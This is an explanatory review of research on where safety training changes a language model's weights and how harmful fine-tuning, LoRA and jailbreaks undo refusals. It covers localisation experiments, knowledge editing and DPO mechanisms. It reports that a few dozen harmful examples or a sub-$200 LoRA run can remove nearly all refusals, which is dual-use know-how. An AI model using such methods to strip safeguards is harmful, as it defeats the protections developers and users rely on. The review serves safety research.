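# Where Safety Training Changes a Language Model and Where It Can Be Undone

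## How safety training and fine-tuning change a language model

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It takes place after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a very large body of text, and it changes the same numbers that the earlier training set. Anyone who can train the model further can change those numbers again. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) on a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers can remove most of a model's refusals, and that training on harmless data sometimes weakens them too. These findings raised the questions of which parts of the model safety training alters, which parts refusal depends on, and whether later fine-tuning undoes the alteration or bypasses it.

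### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, arranged in matrices, and they are the same for every user and prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text to make a prediction, so they differ from text to text. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A researcher with access to the running model can also alter the activations directly while it generates an answer, without changing the weights. Evidence from one kind of intervention does not necessarily apply to the other.

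Most current chat models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of what happens in these layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes an update from a linear projection of this list and adds it to the list. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

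A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it works out how much weight to give every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of what it extracted from them. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) treats each token separately. It multiplies the stream into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps for layer ℓ as

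$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h is the residual stream (they leave out a rescaling step for simplicity). At any depth, then, the stream equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the blocks have added so far. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much each block contributed. They can also speak of a direction in the stream, meaning a fixed set of proportions among its entries. The amount of a direction present in an activation is a single number, which a researcher can read off, increase or set to zero. The weights that fine-tuning usually alters sit in the matrices of the two blocks: four kinds in attention, and two or three in the MLP depending on the design.

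### From base model to aligned model

Developers seldom release the intermediate versions of a model, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the full training sequence in *Olmo 3*. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages on selected material follow. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no dedicated training in when to refuse. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. For the version with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

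Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses. When the pairs show a model following ordinary instructions, people call this instruction tuning. When some of them pair a harmful request with a refusal, it is safety training as well. In symbols, training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes

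$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

as small as possible, where each u is a request and each a is the answer the trainer wants. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. With refusals in the place of a it describes safety training, and with compliant answers to harmful requests it describes the attack that removes it.

Preference methods come next. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct.

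How much each stage contributes to safety depends on the developer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models at each released stage and had another language model judge the answers. On a set of requests called SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the version that answers without a reasoning trace, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On another set, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final version. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the safety improvement in this family, and the later stages, which aimed largely at concise answers and core skills, reversed some of it. Meta, by contrast, trained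 Llama 2-Chat with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data.

Subtracting one set of weights from another gives the two quantities that most of the research compares:

$$\Delta_{\text{align}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{harm}} = \theta_{\text{after harmful fine-tuning}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

The alignment update is the change that post-training makes to the base model's weights. The harmful update is a later change that reverses the safety training, which here means any change that stops the model refusing. The alignment update covers everything post-training did, including the chat format, the tone and the mathematics practice, so subtracting the base weights from the trained weights cannot by itself isolate the part that concerns refusal. A harmful update that was the exact negative of the alignment update would restore the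 base model, removing the chat format along with the refusals, but a harmful update can also be very different from this.

### Rank, singular values and LoRA

An update to one matrix is itself a matrix. Real ones have thousands of rows and columns, but two of each are enough to show how researchers take them apart:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

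When an activation x reaches the matrix, the update adds ΔW·x to the result. Multiplying ΔW by the input (1, 1) gives (6, 0), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 2). The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs. Singular value decomposition finds such pairs for any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a factor called the singular value. Here the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, becomes a vector of length 6, so the first singular value is 4.24. The second is 1.41.

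The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, here two. Their squares, 18 and 2, add up to the sum of the squared entries, so the first piece accounts for 90% of what researchers call the update's energy. Dropping the second piece leaves a rank-one matrix that is close to the original but has no effect on the input (1, −1). A low-rank update can therefore change how a model handles some inputs and not others. But a singular value measures stretching, and a piece with little energy can still matter a good deal to behaviour if the model often receives inputs that the piece acts on.

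*LoRA* (2021) introduced a fine-tuning method based on low-rank updates. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If B is the column (3, 0) and A is the row (1, 1), BA is the first piece above. The method reduces the number of trained weights only when the matrix is large. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update to it has 131,072, under 1% as many. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

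LoRA restricts weight updates to low rank, so the low rank of a LoRA update is not evidence that refusal itself is low-rank. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different singular value structure, which is a reason to check any finding about one method on the other.

Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare two updates or two directions. They multiply the vectors' entries pairwise, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for exact opposites, regardless of the vectors' sizes. For example, the full update (3, 3, 1, −1) and its rank-one version (3, 3, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.95. Unlike in two dimensions, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always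 close to perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, their cosine is typically about 0.016, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.2 would be far beyond chance, but each vector would account for only 4% of the other's squared length.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers test whether a model still refuses by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests. Many report an attack success rate, the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The simpler way to identify refusals is pattern matching, in which a program searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy and had it score replies from 1 to 5, then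 reported the share that scored 5 as the harmfulness rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, took a majority vote of three judges and found 0.84 agreement with human annotators on a sample.

A reply can be harmless even if it contains no refusal phrase. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model was asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, and it wrote one concluding that there is no link. Pattern matching flagged the reply as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, but the judge did not. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data, 44.6% of its replies contained no refusal phrase, but only 31.8% got the top harmfulness score. When they used ten harmful examples instead, 77.0% contained no refusal phrase and 88.8% got the top score, presumably because some compliant replies happened to contain a refusal phrase.

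In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked 91,090 replies for refusal patterns and also had a judge rate their safety. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 replies. In 92% of these, the reply matched no refusal pattern but the judge rated it safe. For example, one model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". This doesn't count as a refusal under pattern matching, but it gives an attacker nothing. A defence can therefore look useless when measured by refusal patterns and partly effective when measured by the judge's ratings.

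Two other problems can distort the counts. A damaged model may produce gibberish that includes an apology, so Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if the original model also assigns the text a reasonably high probability. Models that reason in writing before they answer can give harmful help in the reasoning and then refuse in the final answer, so Latif and colleagues judge the two separately. They also caution against comparing absolute rates from different judges. A change measured by one judge on one set of requests is much more reliable.

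### How little fine-tuning it takes

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, and the version of Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 different requests. They also tried training on ten conversations that had no harmful content but taught the model to put obedience first, and on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions.

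| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents. The harmless datasets weakened safety much less than the harmful examples did, but they can affect users with no bad intent. Explanations range from forgetting to a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Qi and colleagues took the harmful-example results to suggest that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". That is a reasonable guess,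 but the experiment does not establish it. The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can undo refusal, but measuring how much safety training changed the model requires examining the weights.

The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that safety training could be undone in large models too. With one GPU and under $200, they used LoRA to fine-tune all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, up to 70 billion weights. The original 70B model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests. The fine-tuned one refused five, taking the higher of two counts, one by pattern matching and one by a human reader. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the loss of refusals was not caused by general damage to the model. A low-rank change is therefore enough to remove nearly all refusals,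 whatever the rank of the change made by the original safety training.

Fine-tuning can still make newer models comply with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models from four families on 100 harmful examples each. The models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards, when a judge rated 84% to 98% of their replies unsafe. Five examples were enough for Llama 3.1 8B, while Tulu 3 and the smaller OLMo 2 model resisted ten but not 25. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 resisted every supervised method they tried, but not a preference method. The models in both studies are open-weight releases from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion weights, which is small by late-2026 standards. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the largest current systems, whose weights outside researchers mostly cannot examine.

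## Four meanings of where safety is in a model

A few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, so a developer may want to find and protect the part of the model that produces them. Researchers have proposed many candidates, including particular layers, neurons and directions. The proposals conflict partly because "where safety is" has at least four meanings. It can refer to the weights that safety training changed, to the parts that refusal needs in order to work, to the parts that restore refusal when someone copies them into a model that lacks it, or to the parts that keep refusal intact if an attacker cannot change them. A developer building a defence needs to find the parts described by the fourth meaning, but most experiments measure something else.

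### Four questions and their experiments

| Question | Experiment | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights did safety training change? | Weight difference | Subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's |
| Which parts does refusal need? | Ablation | Removes a part, usually by setting it to zero, and counts refusals |
| Which parts restore refusal? | Patching | Copies a part of a refusing model into a compliant one |
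| Which parts keep refusal if protected? | Freezing under attack | Forbids some weights to change and fine-tunes the rest on harmful examples |

The weight difference is the alignment update defined earlier, which mixes refusal with everything else the model learned in post-training. Computing it requires two sets of weights but no prompts. It leaves out anything that was already in place after pretraining and that safety training only used.

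Some of the machinery that refusal needs exists before safety training, and ablation can find it. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which already refuse between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one test set. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for every MLP neuron to find a small set that can produce refusals on its own and whose removal makes the model comply. The sets they found contained under 1% of the weights. On a second test set, switching them off cut refusals to below 1% and raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off equally many random neurons had a much smaller effect. But separate searches of the same model returned sets that overlapped by only 26% on average. Because the search was designed to find neurons whose removal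 produces compliance, it shows that such a set exists, not that the model has one dedicated place for refusing.

Patching can copy either weights or activations. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. For each test they kept 30 harmful requests that the trained model refused and the other answered. In a pair based on a DeepSeek model, copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals out of 30 on three sets of requests, and copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27. The MLP blocks hold several times as many weights as the attention blocks, so the two copies were not equal in size. When they copied MLP weights four layers at a time, adding another four layers lowered the number of refusals at least once in five of six trials. Whether copying a part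 restores refusal can therefore depend on what else the researcher has copied.

In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues patched activations from the original model into the attacked one. They ran both models on the same text and, at a single layer, replaced the attacked model's whole residual stream with the original's for every generated token. Refusals returned abruptly when the patched layer was about halfway up the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Patching in activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect. The attacked upper layers could therefore still produce a refusal if they received the right input. But the copied stream contains everything the earlier layers added, so the result doesn't show that the middle layer computes refusal. When they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples, the model still stopped refusing.

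Unlike the other experiments, freezing involves an attacker. The result depends on how many harmful examples the attacker has, how long the training runs, and whether the attacker knows which weights are frozen. Ablation and patching start from a finished model, so they don't show what training would do if some of the weights were frozen.

### A model with three weights

The four answers differ even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that it gives each request a refusal score

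$$r = w_1 w_2 h + b$$

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and that it refuses when r is above 0.5. One can think of w₁ as an early layer that detects harm, w₂ as a later layer that turns the detection into a refusal, and b as a general tendency to refuse. The base model has (w₁, w₂, b) = (1, 0, 0). It detects harm but does nothing about it, so r is 0. Safety training sets w₂ to 1, which raises r to 1 for harmful requests.

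The weight difference contains only w₂, because training did not change w₁. Ablation identifies both weights, since setting either one to zero brings r down to 0 and stops refusal. Copying w₂ from the trained model into the base model makes it refuse, while copying w₁ has no effect because the base model already has that value.

Now suppose that an attacker wants to bring r down to 0.5 with the smallest possible change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each weight. Reversing the safety training directly means lowering w₂ from 1 to 0.5, a change of length 0.5. There is a shorter way. The slope of r with respect to the three weights is (w₂, w₁, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) in the trained model, so the steepest way down lowers all three equally. Lowering each by t gives

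$$(1-t)^2 - t = 0.5, \qquad t \approx 0.177, \qquad \text{length} = \sqrt{3}\,t \approx 0.31$$

Two thirds of this change, measured by squared length, is in weights that safety training did not change. If a defender freezes w₂, the score becomes w₁ + b, and the attacker lowers w₁ and b by 0.25 each.

| Frozen weights | Weights the attacker changes | Length of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | w₁, w₂ and b | 0.31 |
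| w₂ | w₁ and b | 0.35 |
| w₁ and w₂ | b | 0.50 |
| w₁ and b | w₂ | 0.50 |

Freezing the only weight that safety training changed makes the attack only 15% longer. Freezing the two weights that refusal depends on makes it 63% longer, but freezing w₁ and b, the two weights that safety training never changed, has the same effect.

Patching the attacked model is no better a guide. After the 0.31 attack, the weights are about (0.82, 0.82, −0.18). Restoring any one of them to its original value brings r back to 0.65 or more, and the model refuses again. This works even for b, which training did not change and refusal did not need. But if the attacker had lowered only b, restoring w₂ would do nothing, because w₂ would still have its trained value. Training can also change a weight that refusal does not need. If training had also raised b to 0.1, the weight difference would include b, but setting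 b to zero would leave r at 1.

One implication does hold in principle. If freezing some weights preserved refusal under every possible change to the other weights, then copying the original values of those frozen weights into any attacked model would restore refusal, because the resulting model would differ from the original only in the other weights. No experiment can show that freezing works against every possible change, since each one tests a limited number of attacks.

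The toy model proves that the answers can differ, but it omits most of what determines how much they differ in practice. It has no redundancy, whereas a real network may contain several parts that can each produce a refusal. Its attacker knows the exact slope and minimizes only the length of the change, whereas a real attacker has limited data and training time and wants the model to stay useful. Lowering w₁ has no side effects in the toy model, but the weights that detect harm in a real model probably serve other purposes too. Harmful requests also vary, so a single h can't represent them all. Finally, real models have far more weights. If a score depended equally on n weights and were linear in them, the shortest attack would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and freezing half the weights would lengthen it by only 41%. With billions of weights, an attacker could easily succeed by changing only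 the unfrozen ones.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers studying factual knowledge ran into the same difficulty before those studying refusal did. They wanted to correct single facts in a model by changing a few weights, and it seemed natural to find where the model stores a fact and edit the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works.

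They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, copies in activations from the clean run at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

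$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the copied activations contain nearly all the information the model needs for the answer.

Hase and colleagues made most of their edits with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If facts are best edited where the model stores them, the edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

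The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the editing method's default, its correlation with edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits around layer 6 also changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

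The 94.7% should be read with caution because the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation between facts for tracing to predict, and much of the effect of layer choice presumably comes from failures at the last layer. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more in many of these combinations, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. Tracing did best when the editing task copied the tracing procedure, including its noise, but even then an early-to-middle layer was the better choice whatever the tracing result. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts that tracing placed in a few layers made no difference.

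They explain this by the way layers add to the residual stream. An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so editing one layer can correct a fact stored in another. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing shows where information is present while the model computes an answer, not where changing the weights would best alter that answer. The experiments cover short English statements and two models of at most 6 billion weights, and none involves an opponent trying to undo the edit. They are a precedent for keeping the four questions separate, but they are not evidence about refusal.

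### Later tests of the same assumption

Causal tracing itself may be part of the trouble. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a test in which tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. How well tracing predicts the success of edits also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. A researcher would have to make the edits to find out whether tracing predicted their success.

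Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed that edits guided by causal tracing often do no better than edits to the whole model, but they attributed this to the kind of localisation used. They argued that tracing favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer over the parts that look it up. They identified the MLP layers in which information about an athlete's sport first enters the residual stream, and edited only those. Then they retrained the edited models on half of the altered facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a defence, because the retraining acts as an attack. However, the evidence for the advantage comes from one task with 16 or 64 athletes. On a second dataset,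 retraining recovered almost nothing whichever parts they had edited.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) gives another favourable case, in which a model that handles images and text is trained to forget particular people. Of the options tested, only limiting the changes to the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but changing them achieved very little.

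Other researchers avoided the problem of imperfect localisation by choosing in advance where to store the knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that froze layers) trained new facts into a random 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks add to the residual stream. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across two models and four removal methods, changing the vectors that stored the facts was not significantly better at removing them while keeping other knowledge. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts through known sets of weights. A localisation score identified those weights almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they were the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. A LoRA update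 was better for 35 of the 36. The best weights to change also depended on the training objective, and the sets selected for two closely related objectives overlapped by about 14%.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result with a similar design, planting invented personal details in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. On email addresses in the smaller model, existing removal methods hardly targeted those weights, scoring 0.515 at best on the same kind of scale. A method given the location scored 0.915, and fewer addresses reappeared after further training. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method held up equally well. The methods also differed in their training objectives, so this comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly than the one by Lee, Hwang and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because location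 may matter little for removing a fact but more for keeping it from coming back.

The reverse inference, from a successful intervention to a location, is also risky. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined 16 attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, that an earlier method had selected from a model's 1,024 as carrying truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads' activations made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at random heads mostly did not. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each location, random heads worked as well as the selected ones. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough to match fine-tuning for truthfulness. An experiment that switches refusal on or off from one place therefore shows that refusal can be controlled from there. To show that the place is special, a researcher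 would also need to test equally well-optimised edits elsewhere and find that they work less well.

Another difficulty is that a defender has to choose what to freeze before the attack. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tracked which parts of the models were responsible for various tasks. The important parts shifted during training, even for tasks the models had already mastered, and they shifted much more in attention than in the MLP blocks. The parts responsible for refusal may shift more slowly. Yu and colleagues tracked one set of refusal neurons through safety training, starting each search from the previous result, and the overlap between successive sets fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints. But that training aimed to strengthen refusal, so the result may not hold for an attacker's training, which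 aims to weaken it.

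## What safety training changes in the weights

To check Qi and colleagues' guess that safety training makes only surface-level changes, researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after the training. Most have found small changes to the weights and little sign that the model had lost the abilities the training aimed to suppress. They disagree about where the changes are, and newer work suggests that their location depends on the training method. Even if a change is small, it may not be easy to undo.

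### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used artificial tasks so they would know what a model could do before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a small transformer learned to count certain letters in a string, almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

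Fine-tuning apparently taught the model what Jain, Kirk and colleagues call a "wrapper", a thin addition that redirects an ability without deleting it. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. A linear classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the activations between layers. The result depended on fine-tuning with low learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each training step). The experiments used a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and at a tenth the old ability sometimes faded.

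A second experiment is closer to safety training. Small language models learned in pretraining to write stories with plot twists, and fine-tuning then taught them not to. Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The table compares the control with a model that was equally unlikely to write a twist after the initial fine-tuning.

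| Training steps towards writing twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Saw no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model that had once been able to write twists had a clear advantage over the control. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so the story samples were probably tiny. But the training loss showed the same pattern, falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

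### Toxic language in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference method, to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text in ordinary English. GPT-2 medium is a 24-layer model from 2019. It doesn't refuse requests, so the experiment is about harmful output and provides no direct evidence about refusal.

Their analysis writes the MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

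$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The dot product of the key with the residual stream x measures how strongly the stream points in the key's direction, and the nonlinear function σ turns this into the neuron's activation. The block then multiplies the value vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The key determines when the neuron acts, and the value vector determines which words it makes more likely.

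To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's final activations. They then selected the 128 value vectors, out of about 98,000, that were closest in direction to the classifier's vector. The strongest of these promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

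DPO training on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic, lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Yet every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic value vectors stayed practically the same. The residual stream activated these vectors less because small changes in many earlier layers added up to a fairly constant offset that moved it away from the keys of the toxic neurons.

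Much of the offset came from neurons that were almost inactive. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so a change to its value vector reaches the stream much reduced and with its sign reversed. Each change has a negligible effect, but the effects add up across many neurons. If 10,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by 0.001 in the direction opposite to the offset, together they move the stream by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in the offset's direction.

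Lee, Bai and colleagues then enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons so that the residual stream would activate them more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, with no loss of general language quality. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

The ability was clearly still there, but the test doesn't show that DPO had worked by silencing those neurons, because strengthening toxic neurons would presumably raise toxicity in any model that has them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, tested the explanation on the same model and three newer ones. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2,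 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%.

DPO had shifted activations slightly across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them pushed the model less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed it more, which left a net reduction. Copying the post-DPO activations of the first group into the original model reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did, or more. Yang and colleagues had selected those neurons because they pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, which makes this result less impressive. Still, their results rule out a handful of toxic neurons as the explanation for most of the change. The value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so the finding that DPO makes small, widespread changes holds in larger models.

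### Null spaces and unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used the idea of a null space to explain how training a model to refuse changes what a weight matrix does to safe and unsafe inputs.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. The rank-one matrix from the earlier example, with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), maps (1, −1) to zero, so its null space consists of (1, −1) and its multiples. The second number of the matrix's output is always 0, so it can't produce (0, 1). The null space that matters here is that of the transpose, which is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. It consists of all directions at right angles to every output the original matrix can produce.

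Suppose that a harmless request reaches the matrix as (1, 1) and a harmful one as (2, 0). Both come out as (6, 0), so the matrix erases the difference between them. Now let safety training add an update with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). For the harmful request, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

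The harmless request still comes out as (6, 0), because the update maps (1, 1) to zero. The update adds a signal only for the harmful request, in a direction that the original matrix left empty. A later layer can use that signal to produce a refusal. But a jailbreak (a harmful request worded to avoid refusal) might arrive as (1.1, 0.9), which would come out as (6, 0.2) and probably pass as harmless.

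Jain, Lubana and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that they trained on an artificial language. Each input combined task tokens, which stood for verbs such as "design", with a string from a grammar, which stood for the thing designed. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and telling the history of bombs are both fine, but designing a bomb is not. The models first learned to follow all instructions. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed "null" token that stood for a refusal. This training used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which also makes the unwanted answer less likely.

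Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning each made a small change to the MLP weights in the last two layers, which were studied most closely. The change had almost no effect on safe inputs, and it added output mostly in directions where the original weight matrix produced little. Activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the change barely affected them. The most effective type of jailbreak succeeded against one of the DPO models 97.2% of the time.

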